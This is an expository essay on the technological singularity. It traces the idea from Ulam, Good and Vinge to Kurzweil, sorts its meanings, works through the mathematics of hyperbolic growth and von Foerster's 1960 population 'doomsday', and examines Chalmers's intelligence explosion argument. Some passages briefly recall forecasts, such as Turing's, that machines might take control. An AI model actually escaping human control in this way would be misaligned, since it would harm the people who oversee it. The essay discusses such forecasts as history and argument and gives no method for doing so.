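# The technological singularity: intelligence explosion, the limits of prediction, and whether the idea is coherent

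## Where the idea came from and what the word means

The technological singularity is a supposed point in technical progress after which change becomes radical and, on some definitions, impossible to foresee. Most writers who expect a singularity think it will follow the creation of machines more intelligent than people, though some think it will come from improved human brains, networks of people and computers, or accelerating technological progress in general. The idea developed among mathematicians, science-fiction writers and futurists. Academic philosophers paid it little attention until David Chalmers published a formal argument for it in 2010. Uziel Awret credits Chalmers with the first detailed philosophical treatment in his *Introduction* (2012) to a journal issue on that argument.

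People have argued for about forty years over whether the singularity will happen, but they don't agree on what the word means. Some mean that progress will become almost infinitely fast, others that a mind greater than any human one will appear, and others that nobody can know beforehand what comes next. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others, so it matters which one an author means.

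### Accelerating progress and clever machines

The word "singularity" entered the subject through a tribute to the mathematician and computer pioneer John von Neumann that Stanislaw Ulam, a fellow mathematician, published in 1958. Ulam recalled a conversation about how technology and the human way of life were changing ever faster and seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vernor Vinge quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) but cautions that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of ordinary progress; Ulam does not mention thinking machines in that sentence.

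Ulam paraphrased the conversation in a single sentence, which is weak evidence for anything more definite. Von Neumann is also credited with a more precise definition, the moment beyond which technical progress becomes "incomprehensibly rapid and complicated". Nikola Danaylov's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012) calls this one "alleged", and rightly, because the words are not in Ulam's passage. They look more like a later interpretation. Vinge used nearly the same words in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* when he pointed his audience to Ulam's tribute.

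The idea that machines might outdo their makers is older than that conversation. In 1847 R. Thornton, editor of the *Primitive Expounder*, complained that a new crank-operated calculator would do harm in schools, and wondered whether perfected machines might "remedy all their own defects" and then produce ideas no human could follow. In 1863 Samuel Butler applied Darwin's theory to machines and concluded that they would eventually replace people. In 1951 Alan Turing expected that machines, once they began to think, would soon surpass human powers and at some stage take control. Danaylov collects these passages, and Awret adds science fiction, from John Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932) to Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956).

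None of these writers gave much reason why machines should keep improving once they had matched people. The statistician I. J. Good gave one in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design machines better than itself. The result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the twentieth century ended.

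Good never called his intelligence explosion a singularity, and it differs from the acceleration von Neumann described. Progress can accelerate without any thinking machine, and an intelligence explosion could start even in a century when progress had been slow.

### Vinge joins the two

Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, used one word for both ideas. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists an opinion column in the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni* as his first attempt at the subject in print. In the column, he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach "a kind of singularity", a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole, and the world would pass far beyond human understanding. The column grew out of his complaint as a novelist that anyone who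 set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

He set the idea out at length ten years later, in a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored. Vinge named four routes by which greater-than-human intelligence might come about:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
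- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, could wake up as a single superhuman mind.
- The link between person and computer could grow so close that the user might reasonably count as superhuman.
- Biologists could find ways to improve the human intellect itself.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and the steady improvement of hardware led Vinge to say he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

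Vinge used the name Intelligence Amplification for work on networks and interfaces. He thought it was very likely an easier route to the singularity than pure AI, because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He proposed projects such as chess tournaments open to teams of people and computers, and low-bandwidth brain links for stroke victims. In his novel *Marooned in Realtime*, AI does not seem to cause the singularity. Hal Finney (1998), in *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, reads the novel as suggesting that technology gives people something like telepathy and they form a group mind. The survivors, who were in stasis at the time, find a world mysteriously empty of human life.

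Vinge expected much the same result from any route to superhuman intelligence. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows. People can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads first. Entities that ran such trials much faster still would leave people as far behind as people have left the other animals, and they would create even more intelligent entities on an even shorter timescale. This is the intelligence explosion Good described. Vinge also concluded, as Good had not, that this is a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and he said science-fiction writers had already run into an "opaque wall" across the future. He called superhumanity the essence of the singularity. Without it, he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb.

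Vinge chose the word by analogy with mathematics and physics. He explained in 2005 that a mathematical singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and that nothing there has to become infinite. In physics, it is a place where the rules change profoundly and what lies beyond is less knowable than what came before. In his survey of the field, *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), Anders Sandberg complains that the term has led people to assume a literal mathematical singularity and ignore the whole idea as unphysical.

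An older use of the word also concerns prediction. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell on "singular points", at which a tiny cause decides a large outcome, such as a rock balanced on a mountainside or a spark that kindles a forest. Prediction fails at these points because the deciding difference is too small to perceive, whereas in Vinge's case it fails because the actors are smarter than the forecaster.

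### Kurzweil's version

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, brought the term to a much wider public with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, and also changed its meaning. Danaylov quotes him defining the singularity as a future period when technology changes so rapidly, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly.

The argument behind it is Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which Sandberg summarises. Evolution, first in biology and then in technology, uses the more capable methods from one stage to create the next, so its rate of progress increases exponentially. As a process such as computing becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, and the rate of exponential growth itself increases. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, but Kurzweil expects a different method to take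 over each time, so that growth as a whole continues.

Vinge's singularity begins when some mind crosses a threshold, while Kurzweil's is a stretch of a curve that he says has been rising since biological evolution began. Kurzweil also predicts his singularity by extrapolating, whereas Vinge's is the point where extrapolation stops working.

### What would arrive, and how fast

Minds well beyond the human range are usually called superintelligences. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms even the most gifted people at nearly everything, from creative work in science to wisdom and dealing with others. A program that beats everyone at chess but can do nothing else is therefore not superintelligent. Bostrom left open whether a superintelligence would be a single computer, a network or cultured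 brain tissue, and whether it would be conscious.

Vinge called a human-equivalent mind that runs much faster "weakly superhuman", and kept "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ from ours in more than speed. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would add up to any human insight. He thought most speculation about superintelligence concerned only the weak kind.

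Writers also disagree about how long the transition to superintelligence would take. A hard takeoff would take days or months, and a soft takeoff years or decades. Vinge defined a hard takeoff more narrowly, as one that takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. He thought people might still be arguing about when a soft takeoff had begun and ended. He listed Kurzweil among the writers who expect a soft takeoff, but in his own 1993 paper he leaned toward a hard one, writing of old rules thrown out "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He saw many grounds for hope in a soft takeoff, but thought a hard one would arrive like an avalanche or an earthquake, and that quite possibly no one could plan for it.

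### Three attempts to sort the meanings

By 1998 conversations about the singularity wandered so widely that they rarely examined any one topic for long. That was the complaint of the economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, received comments from thirteen, and then opened the argument to a mailing list for two weeks. Bostrom was among the thirteen, and he separated three claims that people had been making under one name:

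- Verticality is the claim that progress will become so fast that its curve looks almost vertical on a human timescale.
- Superintelligence, used as the name of a claim, is the prediction that minds far more capable than any human will come into existence.
- Unpredictability is the claim that people before the singularity cannot know what the world after it will be like.

Vinge seemed to Bostrom to believe all three, but it was unclear which of them Vinge meant as part of the definition. In *Singularity* (1998), Hanson forwarded a restatement by Vinge to the list during the discussion. It makes only two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Neither is about speed. The second is also much milder than the claim in the 1983 column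 that the world would pass far beyond human understanding.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI whose work the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supported, sorted advocates of the singularity into schools and gave each school a moderate core claim and a strong one.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. Its stronger claim is that change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, which can be used to predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive.

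Yudkowsky put Vinge in the event horizon school, whose core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future weirder than most science fiction. The strong version adds that you can't know what a smarter mind would do unless you are at least as smart, and so that the future after such minds is absolutely unpredictable.

Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence explosion school, which describes a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology that in turn improves intelligence. The school's strong claim is that if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, intelligence will reach superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

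Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. How he classifies Vinge is open to doubt. Danaylov thinks Vinge belongs equally to the intelligence explosion school, and the runaway described in Vinge's 1993 paper is good evidence for that.

Sandberg found nine senses of the word in the literature. Among the proponents in the table below not yet introduced, Gary Flake is a computer scientist, Valentin Turchin worked in cybernetics, Didier Sornette is a physicist who studies crises, and Theodore Modis is a physicist turned forecaster. The Singularity Institute was the earlier name of the institute that supported Yudkowsky.

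| Sandberg's sense | What happens | A proponent | Nearest of Bostrom's claims | Nearest of Yudkowsky's schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Kurzweil | Verticality, loosely | Accelerating change |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the making of better technology | Flake | Verticality, loosely | Accelerating change |
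| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems produce still smarter ones in a strong feedback loop | Good | Superintelligence and verticality | Intelligence explosion |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Smarter-than-human minds appear | Singularity Institute | Superintelligence | Intelligence explosion or event horizon |
| E. Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vinge | Unpredictability | Event horizon |
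| F. Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation | Turchin | None | None |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection pays more and more but causes instability, and ends in a crisis | Sornette | None | None |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down | Modis | None | None |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress reaches infinity in finite time | Few, if any | Verticality, taken literally | None |

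Sandberg sees three main groupings among the nine: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and the intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He credits Bostrom with noting them first. Unpredictability fits closely, since it is another name for the prediction horizon and the event horizon.

The word "singularity" fits steady exponential growth less well. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by the same percentage before and after any date, so the curve has no special point at which it turns vertical. Kurzweil's acceleration and Bostrom's verticality are therefore related but different claims. An intelligence explosion is a mechanism that, if it worked, would produce superintelligence and probably verticality too, but superintelligence could also come about in another way. Sandberg describes a case in which human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence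 rises in a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt, where a is its starting level and b its constant gain per year. The machines overtake people without any acceleration. The crossing may still look like a sudden jump, because people are less sensitive to differences far below the human level than to differences near it.

The phase transition, the complexity disaster and the inflexion point have no counterpart in either of the earlier lists. Yudkowsky knew of the inflexion point, which the Extropians, a futurist movement, had once used as their definition, but he rejected it because it identifies a moment without offering any premises or consequences. It is also the opposite of the other senses, because it defines the singularity as the moment when technological progress starts to slow down.

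Some writers have given the word up. Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people gather under it and writes about superintelligence directly. Those who keep the word have to decide whether the failure of prediction belongs in its definition. *Re: Black Goo*, a mailing-list message from the early discussions, argues that it does not, because a singularity defined as the point past which prediction becomes meaningless would exist only relative to whoever is predicting. It would not occur for anyone who could say something meaningful about the future of intelligence, however violently the world was changing. The writer would call that point "the horizon" and keep "singularity" for the upheaval itself, partly in the hope that people would be less likely to close their minds to what lies beyond the horizon.

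Bostrom asked what we should say if progress goes nearly vertical and superintelligence arrives, but some people correctly foresaw a good part of what followed. Was there no singularity, or was there one whose nature Vinge got wrong? John Smart would presumably say there was one, since in a passage that Danaylov quotes, he expects technology to surpass human minds but disagrees that what follows must be incomprehensible. By the wording of Vinge's 1983 column, there was none. Bostrom regarded the question as purely verbal but wanted it cleared up so that people would not talk past one another, though twelve years later Sandberg still counted nine senses of the word.

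## Growth curves that reach infinity at a finite date

Some growth equations have solutions that reach infinity on a date calculable from the starting values, called a finite-time singularity. Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite, but researchers have fitted these equations to data from centuries of human history, sometimes very closely. The equations also show how strong feedback must be to produce runaway growth.

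Take a quantity x, which could be population, output or knowledge, and suppose that it grows according to

dx/dt = a·x^(1+e)

Here dx/dt is the amount x gains per year, and a and e are constants. Dividing both sides by x gives the growth rate, a·x^e, which is the yearly gain as a fraction of x. So e measures how strongly the size of x affects its growth rate.

If e is 0, size has no effect and the growth rate is always a. The solution is the exponential x = x0·exp(at), where x0 is the starting value. It passes any level if you wait long enough, but it is finite at every date. If e is below 0, the growth rate falls as x gets larger, and again there is no infinity. If e is above 0, growth is hyperbolic, and the solution is

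x(t) = x0 / (1 − e·a·x0^e·t)^(1/e)

The expression in brackets starts at 1 and shrinks steadily. When it reaches zero, x reaches infinity, and that happens at

t* = 1/(e·a·x0^e)

The initial growth rate is a·x0^e, so the time until x reaches infinity is 1/(e × initial growth rate). If x starts out growing at 3 percent a year and e = 0.5, it reaches infinity after 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or about 67 years. With e = 0.1 it takes about 333 years, and with e = 0.01 more than 3,300. Any positive feedback, however weak, produces a singularity in the equation, but if the feedback is weak, the singularity is so far off that something else will almost certainly have changed first.

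Hyperbolic growth looks much like exponential growth at first. After ten years, the curve with e = 0.5 has risen by 38 percent, while an exponential that also began at 3 percent a year has risen by 35 percent. After 60 years, x is about 6 times its starting value on the exponential and 100 times on the hyperbolic curve, where it is now growing at 30 percent a year. Six years later, it is about 7 times its starting value on the exponential and about 10,000 times on the hyperbolic curve.

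The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity in a finite time because its doublings keep getting shorter. Every doubling on an exponential curve takes the same amount of time, whereas each doubling on a hyperbolic curve takes a fixed fraction of the time left before t* (half, when e is 1). Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into the time before t*.

### Why an exponential has no knee

The "knee" of an exponential curve, where it seems to turn upward, comes from the scale of the chart. People who expect a singularity from exponential growth sometimes point to this knee. On a chart from 1986 to 2026, a quantity that doubles every two years stays near the bottom for most of the period, then climbs through the whole upper half in the last two years. On a chart of the same quantity from 1946 to 1986, with the vertical axis rescaled to fit, the curve looks identical, but the final climb falls between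 1984 and 1986.

Moving s years along an exponential curve only multiplies it by a constant: x(t + s) = exp(as)·x(t). Rescaling the vertical axis has the same effect, so every stretch of the curve has the same shape. The apparent knee, where growth seems to take off, disappears on a logarithmic axis, where the curve is a straight line. A hyperbolic curve lacks this symmetry because it goes to infinity at a specific date, t*, which stays the same whatever scale the vertical axis uses.

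Under Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, the growth rate itself grows exponentially, but growth still never becomes infinite at a finite date. A rate that starts at 3 percent a year and doubles every 20 years reaches 96 percent after a century and about 3,000 percent after two, but it always remains finite. For a finite-time singularity, the growth rate has to rise with some power of x, the growing quantity, and here it rises only with the logarithm of x. Because Kurzweil's curves have no singular point, the date of his singularity has to be set by some other criterion, such as the year when machines pass some multiple of human brainpower.

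### Von Foerster's doomsday

*Doomsday*, published in *Science* on 4 November 1960, is the best-known attempt to fit a hyperbolic curve to history. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it went on growing as it had for two thousand years.

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth, which works well for fruit flies in milk bottles or bacteria in a dish. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought this might hold only for creatures that can't communicate and so have to compete. People can form coalitions, and in the extreme case the whole population acts as one player in a game against nature, with each extra person making that player more effective. They therefore made the growth rate proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the population. This is the equation above with e = 1/k.

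They found 24 independent estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and used least squares to extract the constants. The result was

N = 1.79×10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The typical deviation of the data from the curve was about 7 percent. The exponent k came out at 0.990, which makes e about 1.01, so that a population twice as large grows almost exactly twice as fast. Each doubling then takes about half of the time left. (The paper prints this fraction as 0.445, but its own equation gives 0.50.) In 1960 the population was doubling about every 30 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, works out that the formula shortens this to five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

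The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, but the choice of day was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that his paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. The forecast fails even at the late end of that margin. With the date moved to 2032 and the other constants unchanged, the formula still gives about 33 billion people in November 2026.

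Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that the extrapolation could be trusted because the equation would have worked with much older data. Using the population figures of his own day, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own forecast, they wrote, went only 4 percent beyond their last observation. That is true in years, but the predicted population rose from under 3 billion to infinity, far outside the data. They also noted, with some amusement, that the curve fails for the distant past, where it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, much longer than even the highest estimates of the age of the universe.

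Demographers criticized the forecast. Some letters to Science called the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), and the three researchers replied by defending both the mathematics and the conclusion. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) mentions the objection that a human population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. It also quotes Harold Dorn, who wrote in 1962 that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable.

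Dorn was wrong about that. The economist Javier Birchenall recalled in an October 2026 essay in Science that conventional projections repeatedly came out too low in the 1960s and 1970s, and that the hyperbola did better. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby titled an update in the same journal "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* puts the population ahead of the curve even at the halfway point, around 1994. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to lose accuracy around then.

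The table gives the formula's value at the start of each year and the approximate actual population. The actual figure for 1960 comes from Gibbs, and the 2026 figure comes from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). The 2000 and 2020 figures are rounded United Nations estimates. The last column is the growth rate the formula requires, 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

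| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate the formula requires (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14% |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 | 114% |

The growth rate of the world population began to fall about thirty years before the population dropped below the formula's curve, so anyone who compared only the totals during that time would have thought the formula was doing well. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* dates the peak growth rate to 1963, at about 2.3 percent a year. The formula required only 1.55 percent then, so the population was growing faster than the curve. The actual rate fell from that year on, while the required rate kept rising and passed 2.3 percent in about 1984. By then the population was so far above the curve that it took about ten more years to drop below it.

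Growth slowed because people had fewer children. IBTimes UK attributes this to easier access to contraception, more education and paid work for women, and the move to cities. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then decline slightly.

Those who wrote about the paper in 2026 disagree about what went wrong, and whether anything did. Birchenall thinks the mathematics was sound but that von Foerster wrongly assumed the conditions of his own time were permanent. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) reports Birchenall's counterexample that an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated Neolithic trends would have expected today's population by the year 1000.

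Later data support him, and by two accounts the law of two millennia held for roughly three centuries. Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, fits population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and finds that growth was at first exponential, on a timescale of about 3,000 years, and became hyperbolic only around 1700. The demographer Dalkhat Ediev gives a similar range in the Tiroler Tageszeitung article *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, where he calls the fit exceptional from 1600 to about the middle of the twentieth century.

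Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, objects that Birchenall takes a tongue-in-cheek paper too seriously. He thinks that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday and expected some control mechanism to keep the population within bounds. Von Foerster's paper supports the first claim, since its forecast is conditional from the subtitle on. The second claim goes too far, because von Foerster and colleagues proposed their "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, as something people would have to build deliberately and would find extraordinarily difficult. They wanted to cut the birth rate by about half, and it has since fallen slightly more than that without a worldwide mechanism.

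### People, ideas and output

Von Foerster's coalitions explain only loosely why more people should mean faster growth. The economist Michael Kremer gave a more exact reason in 1993, in a model that Sandberg sets out. Output Y depends on population L and technology A:

Y = Y0·(A·L)^(1−α)

where Y0 is a constant and α lies between 0 and 1. Because the exponent is below 1, doubling the population without improving technology less than doubles output. Kremer then assumes that output per person stays at subsistence level, because the population grows until it has eaten up any surplus. Population can therefore rise only as far as technology allows, and L is proportional to A^((1−α)/α).

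The last assumption concerns where technology comes from. Larger populations contain more inventors, and inventors build on what already exists, so dA/dt = B·L·A, with B a constant. The growth rate of technology is then B·L, and the growth rate of population is (1−α)/α times as much. Multiplying by L gives

dL/dt = [B(1−α)/α]·L²

This is hyperbolic growth with e equal to exactly 1, close to the 1.01 that von Foerster and colleagues estimated from the data without using any economics.

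The model also makes it fairly clear that the link from output to population broke. For most of history people turned extra output into extra children. When they began to turn it into higher living standards, output per person rose, population growth slowed, and the supply of inventors no longer kept pace with technology. The blogger Scott Alexander (2019), in *1960*, calls this the cancellation of the singularity. He suggests that AI could restart the loop by letting people turn money directly into researchers. He doesn't claim to have settled how much progress the extra research would produce, and the SSC Podcast (2019) version of the essay opens with a warning that it is very speculative.

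Sandberg describes an extension of the model that can reach infinity in finite time even if the population never changes. In this version, machinery and other capital also contribute to research. Technology raises output, people save part of the output as capital, and the capital helps to produce more technology. If new technology depends on capital to the power β and on existing technology to the power θ, this happens whenever β + θ is greater than 1, even if both exponents are below 1.

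The systems scientist Francis Heylighen has used the same kind of reasoning to defend the hyperbolic view of history against the 1970s slowdown in population growth. He compares the slowdown to a species switching from having many short-lived offspring to having few and investing more in each. Better-educated people contribute more to technology, so education could sustain the feedback in place of population growth. The idea is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory is now consistent with both fast and slow population growth.

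If population was only a stand-in for productive capacity, world output is a better measure. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, an economist at the foundation Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic model to estimates of gross world product from 10,000 BCE onward. He included random shocks, so his fit gives a range of dates for the singularity, with a median of 2047. Since output can't become infinite, Roodman took this as a sign that the world economy may be much less stable than its recent steady growth suggests, rather than as a forecast.

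His curve has the same weakness as the population curve. A hyperbola requires the growth rate to keep rising, but world output has grown by a few percent a year for decades. Other curves also fit the long record, which Hanson has described as a series of separate exponential eras.

### What an infinity in a model means

The economist Robert Solow held that infinite knowledge in finite time is impossible, and later growth theorists have used this condition to decide which equations to allow. Sandberg quotes a 2007 paper that adds a second condition, that knowledge can shrink to zero only in the infinitely distant past. A positive e breaks the first condition because knowledge becomes infinite at some future date, and a negative e breaks the second because knowledge starts from zero at some past date. Only e = 0 meets both conditions, so the economists conclude that knowledge must grow exponentially.

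The argument derives an exact value of e from a ban on infinity, without measuring e. It rules out every other value because each gives unacceptable results if the equation holds for all time, but Sandberg sees no good reason to require that of such a simplified model. An equation can describe growth well for a few centuries and then stop applying.

Exponential growth can't go on forever either, at least in anything that uses up resources. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume of space that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually overtakes a cube. Knowledge can grow further, but not without limit. Sandberg cites a physical bound of about 10^43 bits on the information that a one-kilogram system with a radius of one metre can store.

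The physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same infinities. They agree that singularities are "not present in reality" but argue that they "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They compare the singular date to the critical point where a material changes phase, and the old equation fails because the system is about to behave differently.

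Rein Taagepera had already built a model like this, linking population to technology and to resources that can run out. His equations produce hyperbolic growth while resources are plentiful, the population is small, and technology is at an early stage, but they never reach infinity. If resources run out first, the population levels off and probably declines. If recycling improves in time, hyperbolic growth continues for a while longer. If the population becomes very large while resources remain, growth changes to a slower form that is still faster than exponential. The switch from one form to another can be very quick.

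The population record fits Johansen and Sornette better than it fits Solow's rule, though only in part. An equation that Solow's test would have rejected gave better projections than the conventional ones for two decades, and a change of regime did follow. But growth began to slow in the 1960s, when the rate was only about 2 percent a year and the supposed critical point in 2026 was still some sixty years away. A reader in 1960 could have deduced from the infinity in the formula that the trend would have to break before the end of 2026, but not that it would break within three years or that growth would slow.

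## The argument that machines would design better machines

I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) spells out the further step needed to conclude that such a machine can improve on itself. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it is no better than the best machine people can design. If it can design a machine better than that, it can design one better than itself.

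That much follows, if people can build the first machine at all. But an explosion requires the same step to work for the second machine, the third and the fiftieth, and there the definition is no help, because it compares machines only with people. Good called the explosion unquestionable, but he was relying on several assumptions he did not state:

- A more intelligent designer is a better designer at every level, including levels far above the human one.
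- There is always a better design within the designer's reach.
- Each machine builds the successor it is able to build.
- The improvements add up to something large.
- The generations follow one another quickly.

A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks parodied the argument by defining a superteacher as someone we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Because teaching teachers is part of teaching, the parody goes, a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his 2012 answer to 26 commentaries, Chalmers suggests two problems with the parody. We may not know how to produce a superteacher, and a teacher who is 10 percent better than another may not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, especially as they approach the limits of the human brain. Anyone who accepts Good's argument but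 rejects the parody has to show that designing machines is different.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. AI, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument then runs:

1. AI will exist before long.
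2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. Therefore AI++ will exist before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He chose these loose limits because they make the premises easier to defend. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

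Chalmers adds the condition "absent defeaters" to all four lines. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. If the definition covered anything that prevents a singularity, the argument would conclude only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money. Others involve motives. People might decide against building AI+, governments might forbid it, or the machines might not want successors, perhaps because their designers made them that way.

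Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely thing to stop the process. A single AI+ that strongly wanted to create a more intelligent one might restart it, but only if it came first, because otherwise other AI+ systems could hold it back. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US government would step in to stop it, they agreed that it wouldn't, because it would fear that a foreign power would get there first.

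### Can people build a human-level machine?

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that such a simulation would be AI. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

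Some philosophers deny that a computer could do what a brain does. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue that human thought goes beyond any algorithm, and Hubert Dreyfus argues that it doesn't consist of following rules. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't require a conventional computer. If the brain relies on some unusual physical process, engineers could use that process too. John Searle and Ned Block object that a perfect simulation might still lack a mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, since a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

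Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom weakened the evolutionary argument in the 2012 exchange by pointing out that intelligence may evolve only by extraordinary luck. Any creature that asks how hard it is for intelligence to evolve must live where that luck occurred, so our own existence is little evidence of the difficulty. Chalmers thought other evidence, such as the separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses, partly answered this objection, but he made the evolutionary argument secondary to the one from brain simulation.

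Little of the current dispute depends on this premise. The philosopher David Thorstad, who has written the most detailed recent critique, grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence.

### Can people go beyond it?

The second premise depends on how people make the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible because parents can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children. Brain simulation isn't obviously extendible either, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Machine learning and artificial evolution probably are extendible, since engineers can improve the algorithm and run it for longer.

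Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised, doubted that superhuman machines would follow quickly from human-level ones. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not used it to make people smarter, so he saw no reason to expect human-level machines to do better. The machines might think faster, but he argued that a large group of people can achieve much the same by dividing up the work. He thought real progress would require better ideas about what intelligence is.

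The notion of an extendible method answers much of this. The builders of an AI can improve the process they used to design it and run it again, which nobody can do with the brain because nobody designed it. But if the first human-level machine were a scanned brain that its makers didn't understand, they would be in nearly the position More describes. Chalmers would then have to rely on his expectation that simulated brains would speed up the search for a better method.

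Human intelligence may also be close to the maximum, or at a local peak, where every small change makes it worse. Chalmers finds it implausible that evolution stopped so near the maximum. He also thinks designers could escape a local peak because they can recognize a promising design that is very different from the current one and go straight to it, which evolution can't do.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. That may well be true, but the second premise requires only a small extension, enough to pass the most intelligent human. The third premise does require a long series of improvements, but Chalmers expects successive machines to invent new methods as they go.

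### The proportionality thesis

Most of the weight of the argument rests on the third premise, and in particular on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Write I for the intelligence of a system and D for the intelligence of the best system it could design. The thesis is then that, for any two systems a and b,

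D(a)/D(b) ≥ I(a)/I(b) whenever I(a) > I(b)

Suppose people build a machine that is 10 percent more intelligent than they are. By the thesis, its best design is at least 10 percent better than theirs. Their best design is at least as good as the machine, because they built it. So the machine can design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to the successor. After n generations, intelligence is at least 1.1^n times the human level. If superintelligence means 100 times the human level, the figure Chalmers uses as an illustration, it arrives by the 49th generation.

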